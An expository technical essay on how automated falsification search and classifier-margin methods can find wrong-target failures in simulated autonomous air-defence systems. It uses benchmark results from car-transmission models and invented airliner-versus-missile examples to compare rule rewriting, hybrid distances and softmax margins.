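# Searching for wrong-target failures in autonomous weapons when the failure has no continuous margin

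## Why automated search struggles with wrong-target failures

An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a person approving each engagement. To do this, it keeps a track for every object its sensors detect, which is a running record of the object's position, motion and class (a category such as airliner, fighter or missile). A wrong-class engagement happens when the weapon engages an object because the system assigned it to the wrong class, for example when it fires on an airliner it has classified as a missile. Such failures should be rare in a mature system, and testers cannot fly real airliners past a live air-defence battery to find them, so they search in simulation. Simulated scenarios can differ in so many details that testers leave much of the search to a program.

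The established form of this search is falsification, the automated search for any simulated input that makes a system break a stated rule. It was developed for cars, aircraft and other cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, trace the version that dominates today to 2009 work by Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas. Falsification is convenient because the tester need not understand how the system works internally. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that formal proof methods scale poorly to large systems, including neural networks with millions of parameters, so feeding in inputs and watching outputs is often the only feasible option. A weapon that uses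 a neural network as its classifier would be one such system.

Falsification works well when every run yields a number for how close the system came to breaking the rule. That number is easy to supply for a collision but not for a wrong-class engagement, because of how the search turns rules into scores.

### The search loop

A falsification tool has four parts. A generator turns a short list of numbers into a scenario, for example by reading them as the speeds and headings of several aircraft. A simulator runs the scenario with the system under test in it. A monitor compares the recorded run with the rule and returns a score. An optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the next list of numbers. The loop ends when a score falls below zero, meaning the run broke the rule, or when the simulation budget runs out.

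*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives an example from a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car's speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The generator takes ten numbers, seven for the throttle and three for the brake, spaces them evenly over 50 seconds and interpolates between them. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the car peaks at about 119.6 inside the 20 seconds and the monitor returns +0.42. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches about 120.2 and the monitor returns −0.21, so the tool has found a counterexample. If the monitor had returned only "pass" for the first run, the optimiser could not have distinguished it from a run in which the car never moved.

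### From a rule to a number

Testers usually write such rules in signal temporal logic. Its smallest pieces are inequalities on measured quantities, such as "the separation is at least 500 feet". Larger statements join these with "not", "and" and "or", and with words about time such as "always" and "eventually". Every statement has an ordinary verdict, true or false. It also has a robustness: a number whose sign says whether the run obeyed the rule and whose size says by how much. The monitor computes it from the inside out:

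- An inequality scores its margin, so "separation is at least 500" scores the separation minus 500.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score over the time window, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Corso and colleagues give a distance rule from aircraft collision avoidance that uses most of this. Two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically. Put the other way round, at every moment at least one of the two separations must be large enough. With d_h for the horizontal separation and d_v for the vertical one, the robustness ρ of a run is

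ρ = min over t of max( d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100 ).

In one made-up run, the aircraft are 800 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically at the lowest-scoring moment. The margins are +300 and +50, and the run's robustness is the larger of the two, +300. In a second made-up run, the separations at that moment are 460 and 70 feet. The margins are −40 and −30, so the robustness is −30 and the run has broken the rule. There is a continuous range of scenarios between these two runs, and moving the flight paths closer together lowers the score gradually, which is almost all an optimiser needs.

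The score is an imperfect guide. In the safe run, the vertical margin of 50 feet had no influence on the score because the horizontal margin was larger. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. It gets worse when a rule mixes units, such as engine revolutions in the thousands and speeds in the tens, because the larger numbers mask the smaller ones. Still, a score that reflects half of the situation gives an optimiser some guidance.

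### The same rule with a class in it

For wrong-target failures, the rule is that the weapon must never engage a track whose true class is not hostile. The monitor can easily check this because the simulator created every object in the scene and so has its true class. Like the collision rule, this rule forbids two conditions from holding at the same moment, in this case "the weapon is engaging this track" and "the object is not hostile".

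The difference is that neither of these is an inequality on a measured quantity. Each is a flag, on or off. To score them, let e(t) be +1 while the weapon is engaging the track and −1 otherwise, and let h be +1 if the object is truly hostile and −1 if it is not. The recipe above then gives

ρ = min over t of max( −e(t), h ).

A moment scores +1 if the weapon holds its fire, because −e(t) is +1, or if it engages a real missile, because h is +1. If it engages an airliner, both terms are −1, so the moment scores −1. A run's score is the minimum over time, so it is −1 if the run contains a wrong-class engagement and +1 otherwise. A tester could code the flags differently, as 0 and 1 or as plus and minus infinity, but the score would still have only two possible values.

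All safe runs therefore get the same score. A run in which the system identified the airliner correctly from the first second scores +1, and so does a run in which the label wavered until the last moment and the system nearly launched. The result is a plateau, a region of inputs where the search objective has the same value everywhere and so provides no direction for the search. Software testers call this the flag problem when it arises because a branch in a program depends on a true-or-false variable.

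On a plateau, all the points an optimiser tries get the same score, so the scores show only that the failure was not at those points. The search then amounts to random sampling with added complexity. It can also do worse than random sampling, because many optimisers favour points near those they have already visited, which is useful when there is a slope to follow but wastes trials on a plateau.

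### How much a plateau costs

The best measurements of this again come from the simulated car, because gears are whole numbers and rules about them produce plateaus. The measurements are of a transmission rather than a weapon, so they support only limited conclusions about weapons.

In 2018 Zhang and colleagues tested the rule that a car must be doing at least 20 whenever it is in third gear. They treated the gear as a flag, so the robustness gave no guidance until the car reached third. Random sampling broke the rule in all ten of its trials. Breach, a widely used falsification tool, broke it in six out of ten with one optimiser and none with another. A third optimiser succeeded in all ten, but it ran without any randomness in Breach, so its ten successes are little more evidence than one. Guided search was faster when it worked, with successful trials of the six-out-of-ten optimiser averaging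 30 seconds, against 289 for random sampling. When the researchers added an upper layer that forced the search to spread over different regions of the input space, the success rate rose to nine or ten out of ten with every optimiser. The earlier searches had lacked exploration, as one would expect where robustness gives no guidance.

More recent tools still have this problem. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model as the optimiser, gave it the signal names and the text of the rule, and beat the best competing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark rules. Two of its failures were on gear rules, which require the car to stay in first gear (AT51) or fourth gear (AT54) for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In ten campaigns of up to 100 simulations each, the language model never found a violation of either rule. The researchers attribute this to robustness values that plateau at fixed levels.

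That explanation seems to me incomplete, and their own results show why.

The same benchmark has identical rules for second and third gear, AT52 and AT53, with the same discrete signal. The language model broke both in every campaign, after an average of 1.3 and 2.3 simulations, respectively. Random sampling also found those failures quickly, in about 4 and 19 simulations. On AT51 and AT54, it found failures in only one and three of ten campaigns, respectively, with up to 1,500 simulations in each. A plateau therefore hinders the search mainly when failures are rare, because the search soon finds common ones by chance.

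The 2026 results of ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition between verification tools, support the same conclusion. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists two versions of each task. In one, entrants choose the shape of the input signals. In the other, the throttle and brake must hold constant values between sudden jumps. With jumps, random sampling found a violation of AT51 in all ten campaigns, after about 20 simulations on average. With free signal shapes, it found one in one campaign out of ten, and two of the guided tools, ARIsTEO and Ψ-TaLiRo, found none. Three other tools have perfect scores in the free-shape version, but all three used inputs that were constant between jumps.

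The tool ATheNA reached five out of ten with free signal shapes. Its developers gave the robustness score a weight of zero and used a hand-written score instead, which pulled the first three throttle settings towards 35, 0 and 50 per cent and pushed the brake up. They had obtained these settings by reverse-engineering the car model, so the search depended on people who already knew roughly where to look. FReaK is more automatic: it fits a simplified model of the car's dynamics to the runs so far and solves that model for promising inputs. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that FReaK, the best tool on this rule in the 2025 competition, needed only 8.7 simulations on average.

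The arithmetic of the two-valued score applies fully to weapons because it depends only on the form of the rule, but the simulation counts do not carry over. A gear depends on engine speed, throttle and brake in a fairly regular way, so a fitted model can learn the relationship from a handful of runs. The label on a radar track may not depend on its inputs as regularly.

### An airliner, a missile and two ways to confuse them

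The remedies are easier to compare using an invented example, in which an air-defence system monitors airspace containing an airliner and engages every track labelled "missile". The airliner's track can get that label in two ways.

In Path A, the failure comes from the sensor. A single number, z, represents the combined disturbance from noise, clutter and odd reflections, and it follows a standard normal distribution. When z exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about 1 in a million per scenario, the classifier's output changes from airliner to missile.

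Path B runs through the data link that connects the system to other radars. In 1 scenario in 10,000, the link swaps the identities of two tracks, and the airliner's track takes the label of a real missile elsewhere in the sky. The classifier's confidence stays high throughout, because it classified the objects it examined correctly and the label moved afterwards. All these numbers are made up and don't describe any real weapon or recorded misidentification.

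On path A, the score plateaus at +1, with the same value at z = 0, 3 and 4.7, and then drops to −1. If the monitor returned 4.75 − z instead, any competent optimiser would reduce the score to zero in a few steps.

### Three aims that testers should keep apart

The definition of success in this example depends on what the tester wants to know. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Here, x denotes the disturbances in a scenario, and p(x) is the operational distribution, which gives the assumed probability of each scenario or disturbance in real use.

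- Falsification: find any x whose run breaks the rule.
- Most-likely-failure analysis: among all x whose runs break the rule, find the one with the largest p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: find P_fail, the chance that a run breaks the rule when x comes from p.

Falsification succeeds if it finds either path, and it ignores p. Suppose the tester's generator draws z evenly between −6 and 6 and has no setting for the data link. About one run in ten then has a z above 4.75, so even blind sampling finds path A almost at once. This counterexample is genuine, but it would occur only once in a million scenarios in service, and the search space leaves out the far more frequent failure.

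Most-likely-failure analysis should return the identity swap, which is a hundred times as probable as everything on path A combined, but the search may not find it. One objective that Corso and colleagues describe uses the ordinary safety score while runs are safe and switches to the likelihood of the scenario once a run fails. With a two-valued rule, the safe part of this objective is flat, so likelihood guides the search only after it has hit a failure by luck. If that failure is at z = 5.5, the search can then move back towards 4.75, where the probability density is about 47 times as high. It will then have found the likeliest failure on path A, but following the likelihood from there does not lead it to the data link.

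The definition of failure probability, P_fail, does not require a continuous margin, because P_fail is the average of a yes-or-no result. In the example it is about 1.01 in 10,000, nearly all of it from path B. Estimating a probability this small by random sampling takes many simulations. With 1,500 scenarios drawn from the operational distribution, the simulation budget of ARCH-COMP, a tester has about a 14 per cent chance of seeing any wrong-class engagement, and about a 0.15 per cent chance of seeing one by path A.

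### Four views and where they part

There are four broad views on what the search should optimise or sample when the rule gives it only pass or fail. The first is that testers should rewrite the rule so that near misses count, by replacing its flags with quantities that vary by degrees. The second is that they should use the classifier margin, which is the score the classifier gives the true class minus its highest score for any other class. The third is that they should draw scenarios from a distribution that makes failures more common, then correct for the change to estimate the probability of failure. The fourth is that they should accept pass or fail as the only feedback and train a statistical model on the results to predict where failures lie.

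Three questions distinguish the methods. If a method relies on a substitute score, does that score rank real failures ahead of safe runs? Does the search find the failures that would happen in service, or only those easiest to reach from its starting point? And does a weapons tester need one counterexample, a likely failure or a failure rate?

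## First view: rewrite the rule so that near misses count

On this view, the plateau comes from the wording of the rule, which a tester can change. Software usually makes discrete decisions by comparing numbers. The simulated car has only four gears, but its gearbox shifts up when the car's speed passes a threshold, so the speed minus the threshold measures how close it came to shifting. If a tester replaces the gear in the rule with this difference, the search has a slope to follow.

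The same might work for a weapon. In the rule against wrong-class engagements, the decision to engage needs a slope, but the flag for whether the object is hostile does not, because the tester sets it by putting an airliner in the scenario. A tester who can read the software can look for the numbers that determine the decision.

Suppose the air-defence system uses a simple classifier that labels a track "missile" if its measured speed is above 400 metres per second and its radar cross-section (how strongly it reflects radar) is below 1 square metre (both thresholds are invented). An airliner measured at 250 metres per second and 3 square metres is far from being mislabelled, while one measured at 390 and 1.1 is close. The flag version of the rule gives both runs +1, but a score computed from speed and cross-section would be lower for the second.

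### The flag problem in software testing

Software testers have much experience with this kind of rewriting. When they search for inputs that make a program take a particular branch, they guide the search with the branch distance, which measures how far the compared values are from making the program take that branch. *Recovering Fitness Gradients for Interprocedural Boolean Flags in Search-Based Testing* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that adds two inputs and takes a branch if the sum is 123 or −123. With inputs of −3 and 0, the distance is 120, which the search can try to reduce.

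The flag problem arises when a program stores the result of a comparison as true or false and branches on the stored value later. In the same example, suppose the program stores whether a is greater than b and less than b + 10. The comparison fails narrowly if a is b + 11 and by a wide margin if a is b + 5,000, but the program stores "false" in both cases. The later branch uses only that stored value, not the numbers that were compared, so the branch distance is 1 either way.

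Testability transformation restores them by rewriting the program, without changing what it computes, so that the branch makes the comparison itself. For example, "if the flag is true" becomes "if a is greater than b and less than b + 10". This is harder when one function computes the flag and passes it to another. Lin and colleagues found that pattern in 11.8 per cent of the branching functions in 150 open-source Java projects (9,306 of 78,973). Their method leaves the program's logic unchanged and adds code that records the distances inside the called function as it runs, then combines them into one number for the branch in the calling function.

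They compared this method with EvoSuite, the test generator they had built it on, using 807 functions and ten runs of up to 100 seconds on each. Average branch coverage rose from 47.9 to 51.1 per cent. Coverage was higher on 255 functions and lower on 50. The extra recording slowed the search to an average of about 499 rounds, compared with 681 for plain EvoSuite. On 193 functions neither version covered anything because EvoSuite could not construct the objects the functions needed, a problem that adding a slope could not fix.

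*Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables to Improve the Guidance* (Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser, 2021) replaces the flags themselves with whole numbers called "Certainty Booleans". The number is positive for true and zero or negative for false, and its size shows how far the value is from flipping. A list with ten entries and a list with one are both "not empty", but the second is closer to being empty, so its number is smaller. "And" and "or" combine these numbers the same way as in temporal-logic robustness.

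Coverage rose only slightly, from 77 to 78 per cent over 57 Java classes. Among the 1,761 branches that the search sometimes reached and sometimes missed, the success rate rose from 68 to 71 per cent. Most branches did not depend on flags. The largest gain, from 69 to 79 per cent coverage, was in a class that computed a flag from four conditions and then branched on it repeatedly.

A wrong-class rule is more like that last class than the average one, because every failure has to pass through the flag. The benefit for weapons could therefore be larger than these averages, provided the code behind the flag consists of readable comparisons, but Java coverage figures can't show how large.

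### Counting the steps that remain

A weapon does not go straight from seeing an object to firing at it. It detects the object, classifies it, obtains authorisation and fires, and a run that gets through three of these steps has come closer to failure than one that gets through none. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define a distance that reflects this. It applies to hybrid systems, which switch between a finite number of modes and have continuous quantities, such as speed, within each mode. The distance is a pair of numbers, written ⟨k, r⟩, which a tool computes as follows:

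1. Draw a map of the modes, with an arrow for every change the system can make.
2. Count the fewest changes that lead from the current mode to the forbidden one. This is k.
3. Look up the switching conditions that would take the system one mode closer, and measure how far the current values are from the nearest of them. This is r.
4. If the system is already in the forbidden mode, set k to 0 and let r be the ordinary distance to the forbidden values.
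5. Compare pairs in dictionary order: the lower k is closer to failure, and r matters only when the values of k are equal.

A run's score is the lowest pair it reaches. To apply this to the engagement chain, suppose the system detects an object when its signal is 13 decibels above the noise, authorises an engagement if the object's predicted path comes within 10 kilometres of a defended site, and fires at a range of 40 kilometres. Every run below contains an airliner. In the second, the airliner's measured cross-section is already low enough for the wrong label.

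| The closest the run came to firing | k | r |
|---|---|---|
| Not detected, with a signal of 11 decibels | 4 | 2 decibels |
| Detected and labelled "airliner", at 390 metres per second | 3 | 10 metres per second |
| Labelled "missile", with a path passing 13 kilometres from the site | 2 | 3 kilometres |
| Authorised, but still 45 kilometres away | 1 | 5 kilometres |

The flag version of the rule gives all four runs +1. Hybrid distance ranks them, with the last run closest to failure. Runs at different steps differ in k, so the tool never compares their r values and doesn't have to compare decibels with kilometres.

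Abbas and colleagues also define a simpler version for systems whose switching conditions are unavailable. It keeps the count of mode changes and sets r to zero until the system reaches the forbidden mode. They compared both versions against random sampling in 100 campaigns per rule, each of up to 1,000 simulations. On the hardest rule of the Navigation benchmark, random sampling found a violation in 5 campaigns, the full distance in 38 and the count alone in 47. On another rule, the figures were 34, 63 and 68. On the three easy rules, all three methods found a violation in every campaign.

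Most of the benefit therefore came from the count, and the differences between the two guided versions are small enough to be due to chance. Results for the car's transmission were similar. The researchers' tool could not extract the transmission's switching conditions, so they guided the search with the count alone. This search succeeded in 94 campaigns against 55 for random sampling on one rule, and 93 against 86 on another. Neither method succeeded on a third.

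These results are partly encouraging for a weapons tester, because a list of modes is much easier to obtain than a full set of switching conditions. But the count helps most when many small steps lead to the failure, and in the engagement chain the step from "airliner" to "missile" is a single change of mode.

### When one number hides another

A rewritten rule that contains several numbers is open to the scale problem. The simple classifier above gives the wrong label only if the speed v is too high and the cross-section σ is too low at the same moment, so the robustness of the rule "never label the airliner a missile" is

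ρ = min over t of max( 400 − v(t), σ(t) − 1 ).

For an airliner with a speed of 250 metres per second and a measured cross-section of 3 square metres, the two margins are 150 and 2, and the score is 150. If the search then finds a flight angle at which the measured cross-section drops to 1.1, the margins are 150 and 0.1. The score is still 150, although the airliner has nearly lost one of its two protections. If the tester measures speed in kilometres per second instead, the first margin shrinks to 0.15. The cross-section then determines the score in the first run, and the search gets no information about speed.

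In 2019, Zhang and colleagues proposed solving this problem by no longer combining the numbers. The tool treats the two conditions as two slot machines with unknown payouts. It repeatedly picks one condition to work on, favouring the one whose score has so far fallen more relative to its own scale.

QB-robustness extends the idea to rules with many nested parts. It scores one part of the rule numerically and checks only whether the others are true or false, so it never compares a speed with a cross-section. According to Khandait and colleagues, the tool ForeSee chooses which part to score by a tree search over the rule's structure, then runs an ordinary optimiser on that part.

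This suits rules joined by "and", where breaking any one part breaks the whole. It suits the classifier rule less well, because that rule contains an "or". The airliner is safe if it is slow enough or if its cross-section is large enough. While the speed condition is true, the whole rule is true whatever the cross-section is, so a numerical score for the cross-section matters only once the speed condition has failed.

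A third remedy keeps all the numbers but changes how they are combined. *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans* (Eddeland, Smallbone and colleagues, 2019) uses valued Booleans, which pair a true-or-false verdict with a separate non-negative number for its strength. In the additive version, when both parts of an "or" are true, their strengths are added. The airliner's score is then 150 + 2 = 152 at first and 150.1 after the cross-section drops, which the optimiser counts as an improvement. The improvement is small, equal to that from a change of 1.9 metres per second in speed, so the choice of units still matters.

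For an "and" with two true parts of strengths x and y, the additive score is

1 / ( 1/x + 1/y ).

Strengths of 3 and 6 give a score of 2. If the 6 falls to 3, the score falls to 1.5, while the ordinary minimum stays at 3. "Always" combines the moments of a run the same way, adjusted for the length of the time step, so two near misses count for more than one. The drawback is that a long and very safe stretch can outweigh a single moment when the system almost failed, as Eddeland and colleagues illustrate with a made-up run.

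Additive scoring doesn't help when a rule is made only of flags. Each moment the weapon doesn't fire on the airliner adds the same fixed amount to the score, so all safe runs of the same length still get the same score.

Eddeland and colleagues compared additive and ordinary robustness with a baseline that scored every safe run 100 and every failing run −100. Additive robustness did better on four of the eight transmission rules, including one that sets out a schedule of gears. Ordinary robustness did better on two other transmission rules, including one that combines the rules about holding a gear after shifting into it, and on both rules for a fuel controller.

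In one system, which the researchers built for the purpose, the pass-or-fail baseline beat both alternatives. The system has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output breaks the rule by dropping below zero only when both inputs exceed a threshold. Everywhere else the output grows with the inputs, so an optimiser trying to lower it moves both inputs towards zero, away from the failure. A rewritten rule can likewise steer a weapons tester's search away from failures if the quantities in the rule fall for reasons unrelated to the label.

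### How current tools perform

The 2026 ARCH-COMP results show how much a slope helps current tools. Besides ForeSee, two newcomers are relevant. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent, rewarding it at every step based on how the system's behaviour so far contributes to a violation. GLLMPro gives a language model the rule and the scores of earlier tests and prompts it for new inputs. The table gives the average number of simulations before the first violation, for the version of the tasks where inputs stay constant between jumps. Each tool ran ten campaigns per rule and succeeded in all ten unless otherwise noted.

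| Rule | Random sampling | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed stays below 120 | never succeeded | 472.6 (8 of 10) | 30.7 | 1 |
| AT51: hold first gear | 20.5 | 34.0 | 40.7 | 36.4 |
| AT52: hold second gear | 74.1 | 51.2 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| AT53: hold third gear | 1.5 | 1.3 | 13 | 1.7 |
| AT54: hold fourth gear | 47.9 | 40.4 | 23.3 | 161 |

On the speed rule, which has a continuous margin, random sampling found no violation in ten campaigns of up to 1,500 simulations, while GLLMPro needed only one simulation each time. The guided tools had no consistent advantage on the gear rules. CRLFal and GLLMPro were clearly faster than random sampling on AT52, but all three guided tools were slower than it on AT51. With only ten campaigns per entry, a twofold difference could easily be luck.

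ForeSee did well on a rule with four parts to choose from, where its method should help. The rule requires all four gaps in a line of five cars to stay above 7.5. ForeSee found a violation in all ten campaigns, after about 102 simulations on average, while random sampling found one in six campaigns, after about 396.

Writing the slope by hand can also fail to help the search. For AT54, ATheNA's developers replaced the robustness score with one that favoured throttle settings in an upward arc and brake settings in a downward arc. Their tool then needed 119 simulations on average, more than twice as many as random sampling. With free signal shapes, it failed in all ten campaigns, although random sampling sometimes succeeded. A hand-written score is a guess about where the failure lies, and this guess seems to have been poor.

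Language models bring in a different kind of information. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues gave their model the signal names, the rule, samples of the system's output and the moment in each run that determined its robustness. On six of their 21 rules, the first input the model proposed broke the rule in every campaign. No numerical optimiser could do this reliably, since it has no information before its first simulation. The language model presumably had relevant information from the start, such as that pressing the throttle makes a car go faster.

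Such knowledge does not always help. On one rule for a levitating magnet controlled by a neural network, the language model found a violation in one of ten campaigns, each with up to 100 simulations. Random sampling found one in all ten, after about 39 simulations on average. On another rule for the same magnet, the language model found a violation on the first attempt every time. Both language-model tools used GPT-5 models from 2025, so newer models may do better.

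None of these benchmarks contains a classifier. Only the gear rules are about a category, and a few thresholds determine the gear. The magnet and steam condenser benchmarks contain neural networks, but those networks produce control signals, and the rules are about the magnet's position and the condenser's pressure. The results are good evidence that tools can exploit a slope when there is one, but almost no evidence about finding misclassifications, in weapons or anywhere else.

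### Where the slope ends

The rewriting would be harder in a modern system than it was with the simple classifier. If the weapon uses a neural network to classify tracks, its software contains no line that compares speed with 400. The switching condition for the label "missile" is the set of all inputs to which the network gives that label. This set has an edge, the decision boundary, but nobody can read either from the network's millions of parameters and write it as a rule.

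Automatic translation has the same problem. Eddeland and colleagues built a tool that turns requirements drawn as block diagrams into temporal logic, and they used it on 94 requirements for two large vehicle models at Volvo. When the tool meets a block that it cannot express in logic, it treats the block's output as one more measured signal. This can make the scores less detailed, which they illustrate with a rule that limits both engine speed and car speed. The rule has many possible scores when written as two inequalities, but only two if the tool logs just the final true-or-false output. A neural classifier that outputs only a label would be a block of this kind.

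In the table for the engagement chain, the second row would change from ⟨3, 10⟩ to ⟨3, 0⟩. Every other run in which the system tracks the airliner and labels it correctly throughout would also score ⟨3, 0⟩. Radars detect airliners easily, so nearly all safe runs would get that score, and the plateau would return. The remaining slopes are of little use for finding the misclassification, because the one for detection comes too early and those for authorisation and firing begin only after the network has given the wrong label.

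Rewriting could still help with the other route to a wrong-class engagement, in which the data link swaps the identities of two tracks, because the link is ordinary software. Suppose it swaps identities when a position update arrives more than four seconds late. Then four seconds minus the delay is a margin that a search could reduce step by step. In the invented example, this route accounts for nearly all the failures in service, so a tester who rewrites only the readable parts of the system may still find the more important failure. But the tester has to know that the link is worth examining and include its delays among the search's inputs.

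For the network itself, a testability transformation could follow the arithmetic only as far as the last comparison, where the software picks the higher of the network's scores for "missile" and "airliner". The difference between the two scores is continuous, but it is a product of the network's training and not a physical quantity like speed or range. The second view uses this difference, called the classifier margin, to guide the search.

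## Second view: use the classifier's own margin

A neural network's class scores vary continuously even while its label stays the same, so testers can measure how close a run came to labelling an airliner "missile". On the second view, testers should record these scores and use them to steer the search towards the wrong label.

The case for this view is strong because most classifiers compute such scores, whatever their size or design. The tester doesn't have to find readable comparisons in the code or guess where the failure lies. The gap between two scores can serve as r, so in the table for the engagement chain, an airliner that the network has detected and labelled correctly would no longer be stuck at ⟨3, 0⟩.

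### Raw scores, confidence and distance

The classifier margin, the true class's lead over its closest rival, is positive while the label is right and negative once it is wrong. Testers can compute it from the network's raw scores, which may be any numbers, or from its confidences. The usual way to get a confidence is the softmax, which turns the raw scores s into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

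p(class) = e^s(class) / (sum of e^s over all classes).

Suppose a classifier has three classes, and the object in all four of these invented runs is an airliner. We use the last column later.

| Run | Airliner score | Fighter score | Missile score | Confidence in "airliner" | Classifier margin | Fire margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 4 | 1.000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2 | 27 | 8 | 9 | 1.000 | 18 | 18 |
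| 3 | 22 | 20 | 5 | 0.881 | 2 | 17 |
| 4 | 20 | 9 | 14 | 0.998 | 6 | 6 |

Between runs 1 and 2, the missile score rises from 26 below the airliner score to 18 below it, and an optimiser working on raw scores can follow that change. The confidence in "airliner" changes by only about 2 parts in 100 million, and in 32-bit arithmetic both values round to exactly 1. This flattening, called softmax saturation, recreates the plateau for every run in which the network is highly confident, which in a mature system would be nearly all runs.

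A tester who receives only confidences can often recover the difference between two raw scores by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their confidences. This works even for very small confidences, such as the missile's, because computers store small numbers quite precisely. However, if the software rounds its confidences to three decimals before reporting them, the slope disappears.

The third measure is the distance to the decision boundary, meaning the smallest change to the input that changes the label. It is in the units of the input, whereas raw scores have no units. For a linear classifier, in which each score is a weighted sum of the inputs, the distance is the score gap divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. With a gap of 6 and a length of 3, the boundary is 2 units away. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the gap to 60 but doesn't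 change the labels or the distance. A margin of 6 therefore means little by itself, and testers can't compare margins between networks. Within one network, the margin can still guide a search if it tends to shrink as the input approaches the boundary.

### Only some wrong labels lead to fire

Run 4 is much closer to a wrong-class engagement than run 3, even though run 3 has the smallest classifier margin. In run 3, the fighter score is only 2 below the airliner score, but the invented system fires only at tracks labelled "missile". If the search pushed run 3 a little further, it would find an airliner labelled "fighter", which is a mistake but not a wrong-class engagement.

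The search should therefore use a margin against the labels that trigger fire. One might simply subtract the missile score from the airliner score, but this can give a false alarm. With scores of 10 for airliner, 15 for fighter and 12 for missile, that difference is −2, yet the label is "fighter" and the weapon holds its fire. A better definition is

fire margin = highest score among the hold-fire classes − highest score among the firing classes.

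Here the margin is 15 − 12 = +3. It drops below zero exactly when the top label is one that triggers fire, and it ranks run 4 first.

Which labels belong on the firing side depends on the weapon, and the choice matters because classifiers confuse some classes far more readily than others. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) presents a classifier for eight kinds of aerial target, including airliners, bombers, fighters and air-to-air missiles. Its airliners and bombers have the same speed range (75 to 105 metres per second), the same range of turn rates and similar radar cross-sections, while its missiles fly at 200 to 500 metres per second. For a weapon that fires at bombers, the dangerous boundary would be between airliner and bomber, so a search against "missile" would test the wrong boundary.

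All of this data is simulated, with limits on each target's motion from experts or historical records. The speed range for airliners is less than half their usual cruising speed, so real radar tracks may not have exactly the same overlap.

A search can aim at the boundary between two particular classes. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that does this for images. It takes an image of one class, picks the class with the second-highest confidence as its target, and blends features of the two classes with a generative network. Its main objective is the difference between the two confidences divided by their sum, which is zero when the classifier is equally confident in both classes. A second objective keeps the blends varied.

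They compared Mimicry with Sinvad, an untargeted tool that randomly perturbs images in a generative network's internal representation. Each tool could query the classifier 15,000 times per image. On ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, 59 per cent of Sinvad's results had drifted so far that the original class was no longer among the classifier's top two, compared with 7 per cent of Mimicry's. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the figures were 30 per cent for Sinvad and zero for Mimicry.

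Mimicry can change its target label during the search if another boundary is nearer. A weapons tester would have to keep the target label fixed, since the nearest boundary may lead to a harmless label. This search is probably harder than the one Weißl and colleagues measured.

### From distance to probability

Distance to the boundary can guide the search, and under certain assumptions it also determines how often random noise causes an error. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this link to explain why image classifiers mislabel images that differ very slightly from ones they label correctly.

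Suppose that the errors fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary, and that the boundary is a distance d from the original input. Add Gaussian noise that has standard deviation σ in every component of the input. Noise parallel to the boundary makes no difference. The part of the noise that points straight at the boundary is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, and the label changes when this variable exceeds d. With Φ for the cumulative standard normal distribution, the error rate is

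error rate = Φ(−d/σ), and so d = −σ Φ⁻¹(error rate).

An error rate of 1 per cent at σ = 0.1 gives d = 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. Unlike d, the typical length of the noise grows with the number of components. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 components, it is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. The nearest error is then more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is.

Path A was built to meet the assumptions. Its disturbance z is a single standard normal number, so σ is 1, and an error rate of 1 in a million gives d = 4.75, the threshold in the example.

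Real networks come fairly close to the formula. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet mislabelled 1 per cent of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error by following the slope of the network's scores, and most of the distances they found were near the formula's prediction. These results are also good evidence that scores can guide a search. In one case, a typical noisy copy of a panda photograph was 31.4 units from the original, while the guided search found an image labelled "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.189, compared with the formula's prediction of 0.246.

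### When the boundary is not flat

The same photograph shows how the prediction can go wrong. When Ford and colleagues let the search accept any wrong label, it found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, the classifier would mislabel about 38 per cent of the noisy copies at the noise level they used. The "indri" region is presumably narrow or strongly curved, so noisy copies seldom land in it even though it is nearby.

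Path A can be changed to have the same problem. Suppose the label is wrong only when z is between 3 and 3.001. About 4.4 runs in a million fall in that range, and the formula converts that rate to a distance of 4.44, although the nearest error is at 3. The formula can also underestimate the distance, so a network can be better protected against small, deliberate changes than its error rate in noise suggests. Ford and colleagues found that the boundary of a network trained on such changes was farther away than the formula predicted.

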